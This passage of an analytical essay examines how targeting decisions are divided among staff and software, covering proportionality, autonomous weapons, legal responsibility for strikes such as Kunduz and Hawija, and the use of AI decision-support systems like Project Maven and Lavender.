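But a force can follow its process perfectly and still break the law. Sari quotes a later chapter by Ekelhof, which warns that "the law and the procedure are not the same". For example, staff may complete the formal step of positive identification using a single intelligence source that doesn't establish whether the object is a lawful target.

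Proportionality is also harder to divide than verification, because someone must compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage. In the mill case, the liaison officer and the weaponeer know about the harm, and the analyst and the commander know about the advantage. If the weaponeer accepts the damage because he assumes the workshop is vital, and the commander accepts the attack because she assumes the damage is slight, nobody has compared harm with advantage, even if all five separate approvals were given.

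This is a good practical reason to require one person to make the proportionality judgement after seeing both sides of the comparison and any serious doubts. Article 57 does not expressly require a single decision-maker. It refers to "those" who plan or decide, so a board could make the judgement together, provided its members considered the same facts. NATO's doctrine already gives the judgement to the commander.

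Naming one person is not enough, because a commander who approves hundreds of targets in a day may have only a minute for each and may do little more than confirm that others have signed. A force can divide the checks among many people and leave the final comparison to one person or board, but this works only if it limits the number of targets to what that person or board can consider.

### What it means to select a target

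The division of work is harder to apply to autonomous weapons because people use "select" to mean different things. Sari explains that selecting a target can mean the whole process of narrowing down candidates, as Ekelhof argued, or only the choice between targets that someone has already identified. Article 57 uses the narrower sense when it requires an attacker to select, from several military objectives offering a similar advantage, the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

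The word "identify" is similarly ambiguous. Sari finds at least five meanings in the United Nations talks, from a sensor detecting an object to a person legally classifying it as a military objective. He recommends using "select" in the wide sense and asking which tasks people do and which the machine does.

He divides verification in the same way, into four tasks:

1. gathering information about a possible target
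2. assessing how reliable that information is
3. deciding whether the target is a military objective in law
4. confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing the staff assessed

In a planned attack, analysts begin the first task months ahead, quality control covers the second, and the validation board decides the third. But the board works from a folder, and only positive identification just before the attack links that folder to a real building or vehicle. Sari concludes that no single stage fulfils the duty to verify.

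A weapon that finds its own targets takes over some of these tasks after launch. With the radar-hunting Harpy, people decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon selects a particular radar by comparing its signal with a stored library. Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical weapon, modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250, that would search an area for both air-defence vehicles and artillery. It would compare camera images with learned features and rank the vehicles it found. More of the verification would depend on the machine, and on how well those features distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

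The ICRC argued in 2026 that people must make all the legal assessments. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make them beforehand, for every strike the weapon might carry out in the area while it operates. Sari replies that this is impossible. Article 57 requires the attacker to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and at activation there is not yet a particular target to verify. If only humans were allowed to verify targets, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He also argues that nobody can complete the proportionality judgement until the weapon has selected a target.

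Sari argues that the people who launch the weapon remain bound by these duties and have three ways to meet them. The weapon can send its data back to a person who makes the judgement, which is slow. It can make the judgement itself, which present systems cannot do well enough. Or its designers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which limits its military use. He adds that, other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible requires people to take part in verifying a target if they can feasibly do so more reliably than the machine.

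Sari is right that a commander cannot verify a vehicle nobody has found. But if no one can contact the weapon after launch, activation is the last human decision, and it would be odd if the commander did not have to weigh the likely harm then. In their declarations, Britain, Canada and others measure military advantage from the attack as a whole, not from its separate parts. This gives the ICRC a partial answer to Sari, because a commander could try to judge a whole deployment in the same way. That seems workable in empty country, but not over a town, where the harm depends on which vehicle the weapon selects and who is standing beside it.

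The fragmented knowledge in the mill case would also remain a problem. An autonomous weapon sent to find drone workshops might recognise the equipment left in the west wing. But the aid agency's message would not affect the attack unless the liaison officer got it to someone who marked the mill as a no-strike area before launch.

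## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Someone can cause a death in a strike without having chosen it, or choose badly without committing a crime. A state may also owe reparation even if none of its soldiers is guilty of anything. If control is spread over the targeting chain, as Ekelhof argues, the questions of who caused a strike, who decided on it and who owes reparation for it can have different answers. The American attack on the hospital in Kunduz shows how much these answers can differ.

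| Question | What an investigator must show | Answer for Kunduz |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the deaths? | Acts or omissions that led to them | The gunship crew, those who sent it off without the no-strike list, and the staff who missed the coordinates |
| Who decided? | Who chose, and what they thought they were choosing | The ground commander approved an attack on another building, and the crew took the hospital for it |
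| Who was at fault? | Conduct below the standard for that job | The military disciplined 16 people |
| Who committed a crime? | A forbidden act done with a guilty state of mind | Nobody faced charges |
| Which state is responsible? | A breach of international law by people acting for that state | The United States |

According to the American account, nobody decided to fire on a hospital. It can therefore be impossible to attribute a decision, or establish whose choice it was, even when the facts are known. Attribution of conduct is a separate legal rule that makes a soldier's act the act of the state, even if nobody knows who chose what.

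### When a strike is a crime

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or against a hospital that is not a military objective. In wars between states, it is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The treaty has no equivalent crime for wars against armed groups, such as those in which the Hawija and Kunduz attacks took place. The United States, Iraq and Iran have not joined the court, but lawyers often start from the treaty's definitions.

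The court normally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A gunner who believes that a hospital is a Taliban headquarters does not intend to attack a hospital, even if a more careful gunner would have known better. That carelessness can still break the rule that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so a strike can be unlawful without being a war crime.

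Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it was enough in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Many lawyers read the Rome Statute more narrowly. The disagreement matters for any prosecution over the school strike at Minab, because the UN mission based its finding of a probable war crime on recklessness. Under the narrower reading, a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody knew the building was a school, or at least that it was civilian.

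Knowingly risking civilian harm is not always a crime. In an addendum to its report on Hawija, the Sorgdrager committee (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026) repeated its conclusion that the responsible American commander had knowingly taken a risk. The commander had limited intelligence and knew a residential district was nearby. But the law allows commanders to accept some civilian harm, so a prosecutor would need to show how much harm this commander expected.

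### Several honest errors at Kunduz

Criminal law does not combine one person's knowledge with another person's act to establish guilt. At Kunduz, staff at Bagram had the hospital's coordinates, but the crew that fired did not have the no-strike list. A prosecutor would have to find another way to link the staff's knowledge to the crew's act.

Joint perpetration is one way to hold several people responsible for a crime they carry out together under a common plan. At the International Criminal Court, each person must make an essential contribution and have the required state of mind. The Americans at Kunduz shared a plan, but it was to attack an intelligence building that they believed the Taliban were using.

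Aiding a crime requires less involvement. Under the Rome Statute, the helper must have acted for the purpose of making the crime easier, while the Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the helper knew the help would contribute to it. An air controller who passes on a description in good faith meets neither test. Aiding also requires that a crime took place, so if nobody who fired or gave orders had a guilty state of mind, the people who helped them are not guilty either.

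US Central Command reached its conclusion on Kunduz by similar reasoning. Its head, General Joseph Votel, said in April 2016 that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts, and he blamed the strike on human error, faulty procedures and failed equipment. MSF objected that an attack can be a grave breach of the law without being intentional.

The American conclusion is defensible under the narrower reading of the law. Under the broader reading, it depends on whether the conflicting coordinates made the crew realise that they might have the wrong building, which no independent inquiry has tested.

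The finding also did not rule out lesser charges. American military law punishes dereliction of duty and some negligent killings. Commanders brought no such charges, so the absence of trials was partly their choice.

### What commanders must know and do

Commanders are directly liable for crimes they order. They can also be liable for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps, such as preventing them, punishing them or referring them for investigation. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a stricter test of knowledge, which required commanders to have information that would have put them on notice.

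The accounts of Talon Anvil show where command responsibility could apply. A superior officer who receives repeated complaints that a strike cell labels attacks as self-defence when nobody is in danger could have a duty to investigate. A prosecutor would still have to prove that some of the strikes were crimes, because command responsibility requires a crime by subordinates. If the crew and staff at Kunduz committed no war crime, their superiors could not be guilty of failing to prevent one, even if they had organised the mission badly.

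Armed forces also use "command responsibility" in a broader sense. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The navy relieves her because she answers for the ship and for how well its crew works without her. Losing a command is not a criminal conviction, so the navy need not prove a guilty state of mind. An air force could treat a commander the same way if messages from aid agencies never reached the targeting staff. But that decision belongs to its own leaders, who punished nobody after the Kabul strike.

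### When the state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Nobody has to work out whether the analyst, the lawyer or the pilot made the decisive choice, so distributed control is a much smaller obstacle to holding a state responsible than to convicting an individual in a criminal trial.

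However, attribution establishes only whose act the strike was. To be responsible, the state must also have broken an obligation, and the rules on attacks depend on what was feasible and what harm the attackers could expect. A state can therefore accept that it dropped the bomb and still argue that its forces made a reasonable mistake.

Shared intelligence makes this harder to judge. When Dutch F-16s bomb a target that American staff developed, the bombing counts as an act of the Netherlands. The United States is responsible for assisting a wrongful attack only if it knew the circumstances that made the attack wrongful, and staff who pass on bad intelligence in good faith do not know those circumstances. The United States might also have breached its own duty to verify the target, if its staff count as planners of the attack. If neither applies, most of the responsibility falls on the Netherlands,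 even though it had less of the information.

The Netherlands has answered for at least one strike based on an ally's faulty intelligence. Dutch F-16s bombed university housing in Mosul and killed seven civilians after American intelligence wrongly described the site as an Islamic State complex. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm representing the families, reports that the Dutch defence ministry apologised and offered compensation in March 2026.

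When coalition or peacekeeping forces are involved, a court must decide who controlled the troops, and sometimes how much of the harm one state must pay for. In 1995, Dutch peacekeepers near Srebrenica handed over about 350 Bosniak men, who were later killed. The Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable in 2019, according to Detektor (2019). The judges estimated that the men would have had a 10 per cent chance of survival if the peacekeepers had tried to keep them on the base, so they limited the state's liability to 10 per cent of the damages. A court could use the same method when someone missed a check that might have stopped a strike. But the victims' families would then have to recover the rest from another state, which may be beyond the court's reach.

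Under the 2001 articles, a state that drops no bombs itself still shares responsibility if it knowingly assists an ally's wrongful act, though lawyers disagree about whether it must also want the act to happen. Dutch courts have considered the related question of whether a state must stop supplying an ally. In February 2024, an appeal court banned exports of F-35 parts to Israel because it found a clear risk of violations in Gaza. The Supreme Court later ruled that the judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, and gave the government six weeks to reconsider the licence, as Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license* reports.

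Another appeal ruling went further in the government's favour. Dutch News' *Court throws out lawsuit aiming to stop arms exports to Israel* (2025) reports that the judges found a risk of genocide and serious human rights violations plausible, but said it was not, in principle, a court's role to prescribe how the state should prevent them. Both cases were about preventing future harm, and neither decided who pays for a past strike. They suggest Dutch judges will give a government more freedom in helping an ally than in its own bombing.

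### The Hawija lawsuit

Survivors and relatives of people killed at Hawija are suing the Dutch state in the district court in The Hague. It is a civil case about liability and damages, and no individual is on trial. In *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*, the Nuhanovic Foundation, which helps to fund the claimants, puts their number at eleven but also quotes a statement that gives twenty-five. The claimants argue that the state knew or should have known that the attack could cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value.

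According to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the state replied that its forces had studied the movements of people in the area and expected, at most, damage to one neighbouring building. The state told the court it could not produce the target file or the estimates for similar strikes, mostly because they were classified information held by the United States. In an interim judgment on 17 January 2024, the court ordered the state to explain and document its claim that its forces could not have known. Separate judges were to decide whether the secrecy was justified, so the final judgment may rest on incomplete evidence.

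The Sorgdrager committee's findings support both sides. Besides criticising the Dutch for missing the people living there, the committee found that the Netherlands had posted neither a lawyer nor an officer of its military intelligence service at the Qatar headquarters to assess strikes, and checked American-developed targets against the law "on the basis of trust". But it found that the Dutch personnel who assessed this strike acted carefully when they moved it from nine in the evening to midnight.

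The government maintains that the strike was lawful and that the Netherlands is therefore "responsible, but not liable". The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, told parliament this in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026). Her predecessor, Ruben Brekelmans, had apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*. The two statements are compatible if the error was reasonable, and whether it was is a large part of what the court has to decide.

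The latest known status is from July 2026, when an internal note at the Ministerie van Defensie (2026) described the case as still pending.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many officials contribute to an outcome. In targeting, several people may each have been at fault, and investigators cannot tell how much each fault mattered. In other cases, everyone may have acted reasonably with what they had, and the harm came from how their work fitted together. Better evidence may solve the first problem, but in the second there may be nobody to blame except the people who organised the work.

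The responsibility gap is a similar problem with a machine in the chain. Andreas Matthias described it for learning machines in 2004, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A force may wage war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. An autonomous weapon makes choices that its designers and commanders can neither fully predict nor control.
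3. It is unjust to hold people responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
5. If the weapon kills wrongly, there may therefore be nobody to hold responsible, so it is wrong to use it.

Filler uses command responsibility to dispute the second and third premises. Commanders may not know which vehicle a weapon will hit, but they know whether they understand the weapon well enough to launch it. If they don't, they are at fault for launching it. Filler therefore treats any responsibility gap as the result of an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He warns that leaders may use layers of software and approval as a "moral car wash", so that killing seems technically authorised and nobody feels that it was their decision.

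This deals better with careless commanders than with careful ones. Suppose a force has tested a weapon thoroughly and sends it into an area it has good reason to think is empty, but a very rare fault causes the weapon to hit an ambulance. The commander took a reasonable risk and is hard to blame. The strict legal doctrine of command responsibility doesn't help, because a machine is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. The navy's broader version would still allow the force to remove the commander, but that would be unfair if nobody could have done better.

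Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would reduce the responsibility gap by requiring someone to understand the weapon and expect to answer for it, but it would not make that person guilty of every accident.

Kunduz is a problem for Sparrow's first premise, because many people there were at fault but, according to the American account, nobody committed a war crime. If he means that someone must be criminally guilty, wars fought entirely by people already fail his test. If he means only that someone can fairly be reprimanded or made to explain, autonomous weapons could often pass it too. His argument is strongest for weapons so unpredictable that nobody can properly judge even the decision to launch them.

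Under state liability, a state can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures without first dividing the blame among its staff. That helps the families and may make later strikes safer. But it does not satisfy people who believe an individual should answer for a wrongful death, and the taxpayers who fund the compensation had no part in the attack.

### Paying without proving fault

State liability still depends on an unlawful act, so it leaves out people harmed by a lawful strike. In 2022, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a system of "war torts" to cover them. States would pay for the civilian harm they cause in war whether or not they broke the law. Families could claim without obtaining a target file or finding out which of the many people involved made a mistake.

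Some armed forces already make voluntary payments, but they set the terms. After the Kunduz strike, the United States offered families condolence payments of about $6,000 for each death. The Netherlands paid for two community projects in Hawija, worth almost €4.5 million, and has promised about €10 million more. PAX found that survivors mainly wanted a public apology and individual compensation, and argues that neither should depend on whether the strike was legal.

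Yeşilgöz refuses to pay individual compensation for the Hawija strike. She told parliament in June 2026 that such payments could set a precedent and would be hard to make without being arbitrary, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). Two parties in her coalition were open to the payments. The next month she declined to carry out a motion asking her to examine limited payments in well-documented cases, according to written questions in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house.

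Her concern about precedent is reasonable for a government that expects to fight again, although the ministry says it decides such payments case by case. Her practical objection is weaker. In her letter, she calls it almost impossible, ten years later, to establish who suffered what damage, but she also confirms that the ministry has not examined individual victims' files. The government also caused part of the delay by not acknowledging its role until 2019.

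A no-fault system would compensate families regardless of what kind of mistake caused the harm. At Mosul, the pilots bombed the wrong kind of site, and the ministry offered to compensate the families. At Hawija, they hit the intended workshop, but planners misjudged the explosion. This difference matters legally but would mean little to a family that lost its home.

A government could make a no-fault payment without finding out who made the mistake, and it might prefer paying to investigating. Families could then receive compensation while the military kept using the faulty procedure.

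### Can investigators reconstruct the decisions?

Every route except no-fault payment depends on records. In June 2007, Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound in the Chora valley in Afghanistan. The Rechtbank Den Haag (2022), the district court now hearing the Hawija case, found the bombing unlawful. The state said the Taliban were using the compound, but its logs of the hours before the attack did not support that claim. The court also found that the forces knew civilians lived there, according to NL Times.

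The state lost the Chora case because its records were poor. In the Hawija case, the state says that the important records belong to an ally. If the court accepts this excuse, a state will be able to avoid liability by relying on an ally's secret intelligence. If the court instead treats missing evidence as it did in the Chora case, governments will have a strong reason to demand the files before they agree to bomb.

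The Netherlands also failed to produce records of its own. The morning after the Hawija attack, a Dutch F-16 filmed the damage. The ministry told the Sorgdrager committee in 2022 that the footage had been irrelevant and that someone had recorded over it. In March 2025, three days after the newspaper *de Volkskrant* questioned that account, the minister announced that the video had turned up at an air base. The ministry had shown the committee only an edited film lasting 2 minutes and 17 seconds.

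The full footage showed that the whole industrial area was gone and part of a neighbouring residential district was in ruins. The committee concluded that everyone involved must have realised that civilians had almost certainly died. Yet the detachment commander left suspected civilian deaths out of the report that Dutch prosecutors use to decide whether to investigate. Prosecutors heard of them only eight months later. The committee found the ministry's archive in disorder and concluded that officials and military personnel had obstructed its search for the truth.

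The committee's own interview records are also gone, because it destroyed them under the agreed protocol four weeks after publishing its first report. The protocol probably encouraged people to speak freely, but later investigators cannot compare interviewees' new statements with the old ones.

Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, a person's duty to answer for the consequences. Even a complete log may show that the crew over Kunduz read out the hospital's coordinates but not whether the officer who heard them understood what they meant. In the invented case of the truck on the road, the crew's doubt about whether it was following the same truck would be recorded only if someone had voiced it. Investigators would learn more if each approval came with the version of the file that the approver saw and a short note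 of the reasons, the expected harm and any unresolved doubts. Writing these notes takes time, which is scarcest in dynamic targeting.

### The Pentagon inspector general's review

The Pentagon had planned a system to keep better records of civilian harm. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, including a shared database for reporting incidents and a centre to study how to prevent them. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. In May 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of them by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

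The inspector general found problems that predate the Trump administration. The senior committee running the plan did not assign responsible offices until December 2024, and for some tasks it named only "combatant commands" in general. It also relied on offices to report their own progress. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the programme meant to establish who answers for civilian deaths largely wound down as the committee stopped meeting, staff left and the Army stopped paying for the database.

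The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff disputed several criticisms and said that offices were still meeting their legal duties, but the inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no further evidence.

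Other critics find the report too mild. An article in Just Security says it shows that the Pentagon is violating federal law, which is a stronger claim than the inspector general made. The article also questions the political independence of the inspector general's office. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). On the day the report came out, the top American commander in the Iran war said the military had no means of corroborating reported strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped, but only if investigators had put reliable information into it.

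The law that requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year does not specifically require it to say whether AI contributed to them. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding this requirement at a congressional hearing in September 2026, Military Times reports. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned at the same hearing that it may be difficult to reconstruct how some AI systems reached a recommendation. For those systems, investigators might be able to report that a strike team used the software, but not whether the software caused the error.

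## How AI decision support changes who decides

Software that isn't part of a weapon can still affect which targets a force attacks. Ekelhof pointed this out in 2018, when armed forces were starting to use AI to sort intelligence. A program that picks out a few minutes of drone video for an analyst also determines what the analyst doesn't see. If it labels a man in that video "combatant", people who handle the file later may never ask whether he is one. She thought such programs could influence attacks as much as autonomy in the weapon itself, and perhaps more, even though a person still approves each attack.

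Armed forces wanted this software because they had far more video than their staff could watch. At the time, following one drone's camera took at least three technicians. Analysts spent about 80 per cent of their time on routine tasks such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet, and the force could still process only 10 to 15 per cent of the material. Ekelhof therefore thought AI might increase human control by helping staff understand the area better, but that careless use could reduce that control.

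Computers have helped with targeting for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, explain that older programs follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input, as when they calculate an aircraft's range from its speed and fuel. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and it can be hard to find out how they reached a result. Nadibaidze and colleagues also question the word "support", because some of these systems appear to weaken human judgement.

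### What the software does at each stage

AI can do some of the work at every stage of targeting, from detecting an object to assessing the damage. Sometimes it replaces a human judgement. In other cases, the people who designed or configured the software make the judgement instead, perhaps months earlier.

| Stage | What the software does | What happens to the human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks vehicles, people or changes in images | Software replaces much of the watching, and analysts look mainly at what it has marked |
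| Fuse | Combines images, radio signals, phone data and text in one record | The decision that two reports concern the same object moves to the people who set the matching rules |
| Identify | Gives the object a label or a score | Part of the judgement moves to the people who chose the training data and the threshold |
| Nominate | Proposes objects or people as targets | Software replaces part of the search, but staff still validate the target |
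| Rank | Puts the proposals in order | The weighing of priorities moves to whoever set the criteria, but a commander still approves the list |
| Match a weapon | Suggests an aircraft and a munition | The choice stays with planners, who have long used software for the calculations |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after the attack | Software replaces some counting of damage, but people still have to find out who died |

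Detection software can lead to an attack even when a human makes the decision. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in Syria. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Without the detection, he might not have had that decision to make. Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home with two friends, lost an arm, and both friends died. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

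Identification is harder to divide between people and software. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with an invented case in which an army tracks every phone near a disused community centre. Software intercepts a text message, translates it as "launching soon", and matches the phone to a man called Christo. Another program scores his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, and the system classifies anyone who scores seven or more as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, including machine translations from a dialect the analyst can't read. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the score.

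Officially, the analyst identified Christo, but the system would not have classified him as an enemy if the threshold had been eight. As with the confidence scores in Klonowska's interviews, part of the judgement had moved to whoever set the threshold, who may not think of that as a targeting decision. Airwars is critical of military AI and wrote the story to show how things can go wrong, so the story is not evidence of how often they do.

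*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for judging each use of AI separately, and distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets. The distinction is useful because a recommendation is much closer to a decision to attack. In Christo's case, though, the recommendation depended on a translation, so an error in translation, the less sensitive task, could still lead to his death.

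Assessment after a strike can preserve an identification error. If staff record a wrongly identified man as an enemy killed, the strike counts as a success, and the record may later help to train or test the software that identified him.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, first to process drone video for the war against Islamic State. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, distinguishes the project's computer vision algorithms, which are trained on vast amounts of video to detect objects, from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's display, which combines the different streams of data. According to Manson, American forces introduced the algorithms to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

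In new terrain with uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to Manson, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's study. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps recognised a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose figure could fall to 30 per cent in snow. The software Bloomberg described is now at least two years old.

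Officials rarely connect Maven with particular strikes. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for American strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first public statement linking Maven to individual strikes. The strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Neither admission shows whether the software contributed to his death.

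The best-known figures on staff and speed also come from the 18th Airborne Corps. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven in exercises had matched the efficiency of the targeting operation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had employed more than 2,000. The comparison depends heavily on who is counted, since the dynamic targeting cell in that invasion had only 25 people. Exercises also have no real civilians for staff to check for. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one targeteer could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. These figures imply that the average time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds, but they don't show whether the decisions were better.

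In 2026, the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", which secures its use across the American military. Bot Mutiny reports that Palantir, Maven's vendor, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Palantir is describing its own product, and the published figures on speed don't show whether the claim is true.

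### Israeli systems in Gaza

Public knowledge of Israel's systems depends much more on unnamed soldiers. The Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the main accounts in November 2023 and April 2024. They described three programs: the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack; Lavender, which marks people as suspected fighters; and Where's Daddy?, which alerts staff when a marked man enters his home.

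Six Israeli intelligence officers told the two outlets that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. They said the army approved the program's use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. If a tenth of the 37,000 labels were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake.

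The Israeli military denied using AI to identify fighters or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a database could combine sources into a score, and analysts required to examine every target could still do so quickly. But the military has not published the records that would settle the matter, and Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people without privileged access can seldom establish what a system did in a particular attack.

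Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

The officers said that, early in the war, the army allowed attacks expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter. If so, commanders rather than software set that limit, and attacks under it would have killed many civilians even if the program had been perfectly accurate.

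### Maven and Claude in the war on Iran

According to Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the American military has used AI more in the 2026 war on Iran than in any earlier conflict. Unnamed sources familiar with the operations told CNN that tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude had sifted data and flagged possible targets for commanders. War on the Rocks, a defence website, adds that Claude ran within Maven and helped to generate and prioritise targets.

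Officials speaking on the record have talked mostly about speed. In a video that Palantir posted in March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed Maven identifying possible targets and moving them into a queue for commanders to consider. He said staff had previously done this by moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". If he meant "dynamically" in the doctrinal sense, commanders could now use the shortened procedure for more than a thousand attacks a day.

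Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in a legal battle since the company insisted on some limits to how its technology is used. Neither this dispute nor the officials' remarks show what Claude contributed to any one attack. No public evidence shows that a language model chose the school at Minab as a target.

### Do people defer to the software?

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers can measure it by asking people for a decision, giving them advice and letting them change their minds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this method to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. They then receive a recommendation from a human or an algorithm, given with high or low confidence. The recommendation is correct or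 incorrect at random. A control group receives no recommendation. This design separates trust in algorithms from a general willingness to take advice.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran an earlier experiment with a similar task, involving 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more than they should.

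Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to a decision to kill. In a simulation, participants saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50. The participants were civilians in a laboratory and no one could die, although the researchers first showed them pictures of drone strike victims so that they would take the task seriously.

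The Israeli personnel in Schneier's experiment, by contrast, tended to distrust the algorithm. Research outside the armed forces suggests one reason for the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with little stake in the task or knowledge of it, while the other four all used experts on work suited to their jobs. The survey also reports that the bias can grow when people must make predictions, such as whether a criminal will reoffend. Judging whether a man in a video is about to attack is a similar prediction.

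Professional knowledge therefore seems to protect people to some extent, but only if they have time to use it. An expert targeteer with 45 seconds may still have no way to find out that the software is wrong. None of these experiments reproduces a long shift in a war, so commanders can't use them to predict how often their own staff will defer to the software.

### What the Somalia figures can show

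Shabibi's study, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived. It uses Airwars' records of alleged strikes and minimum civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
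| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 reflect a rise in that rate. With totals this small, one or two attacks that killed many civilians could explain much of the rise.

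The design can't show that Maven caused either change, because the rules for attacks changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump, and did not mention AI.

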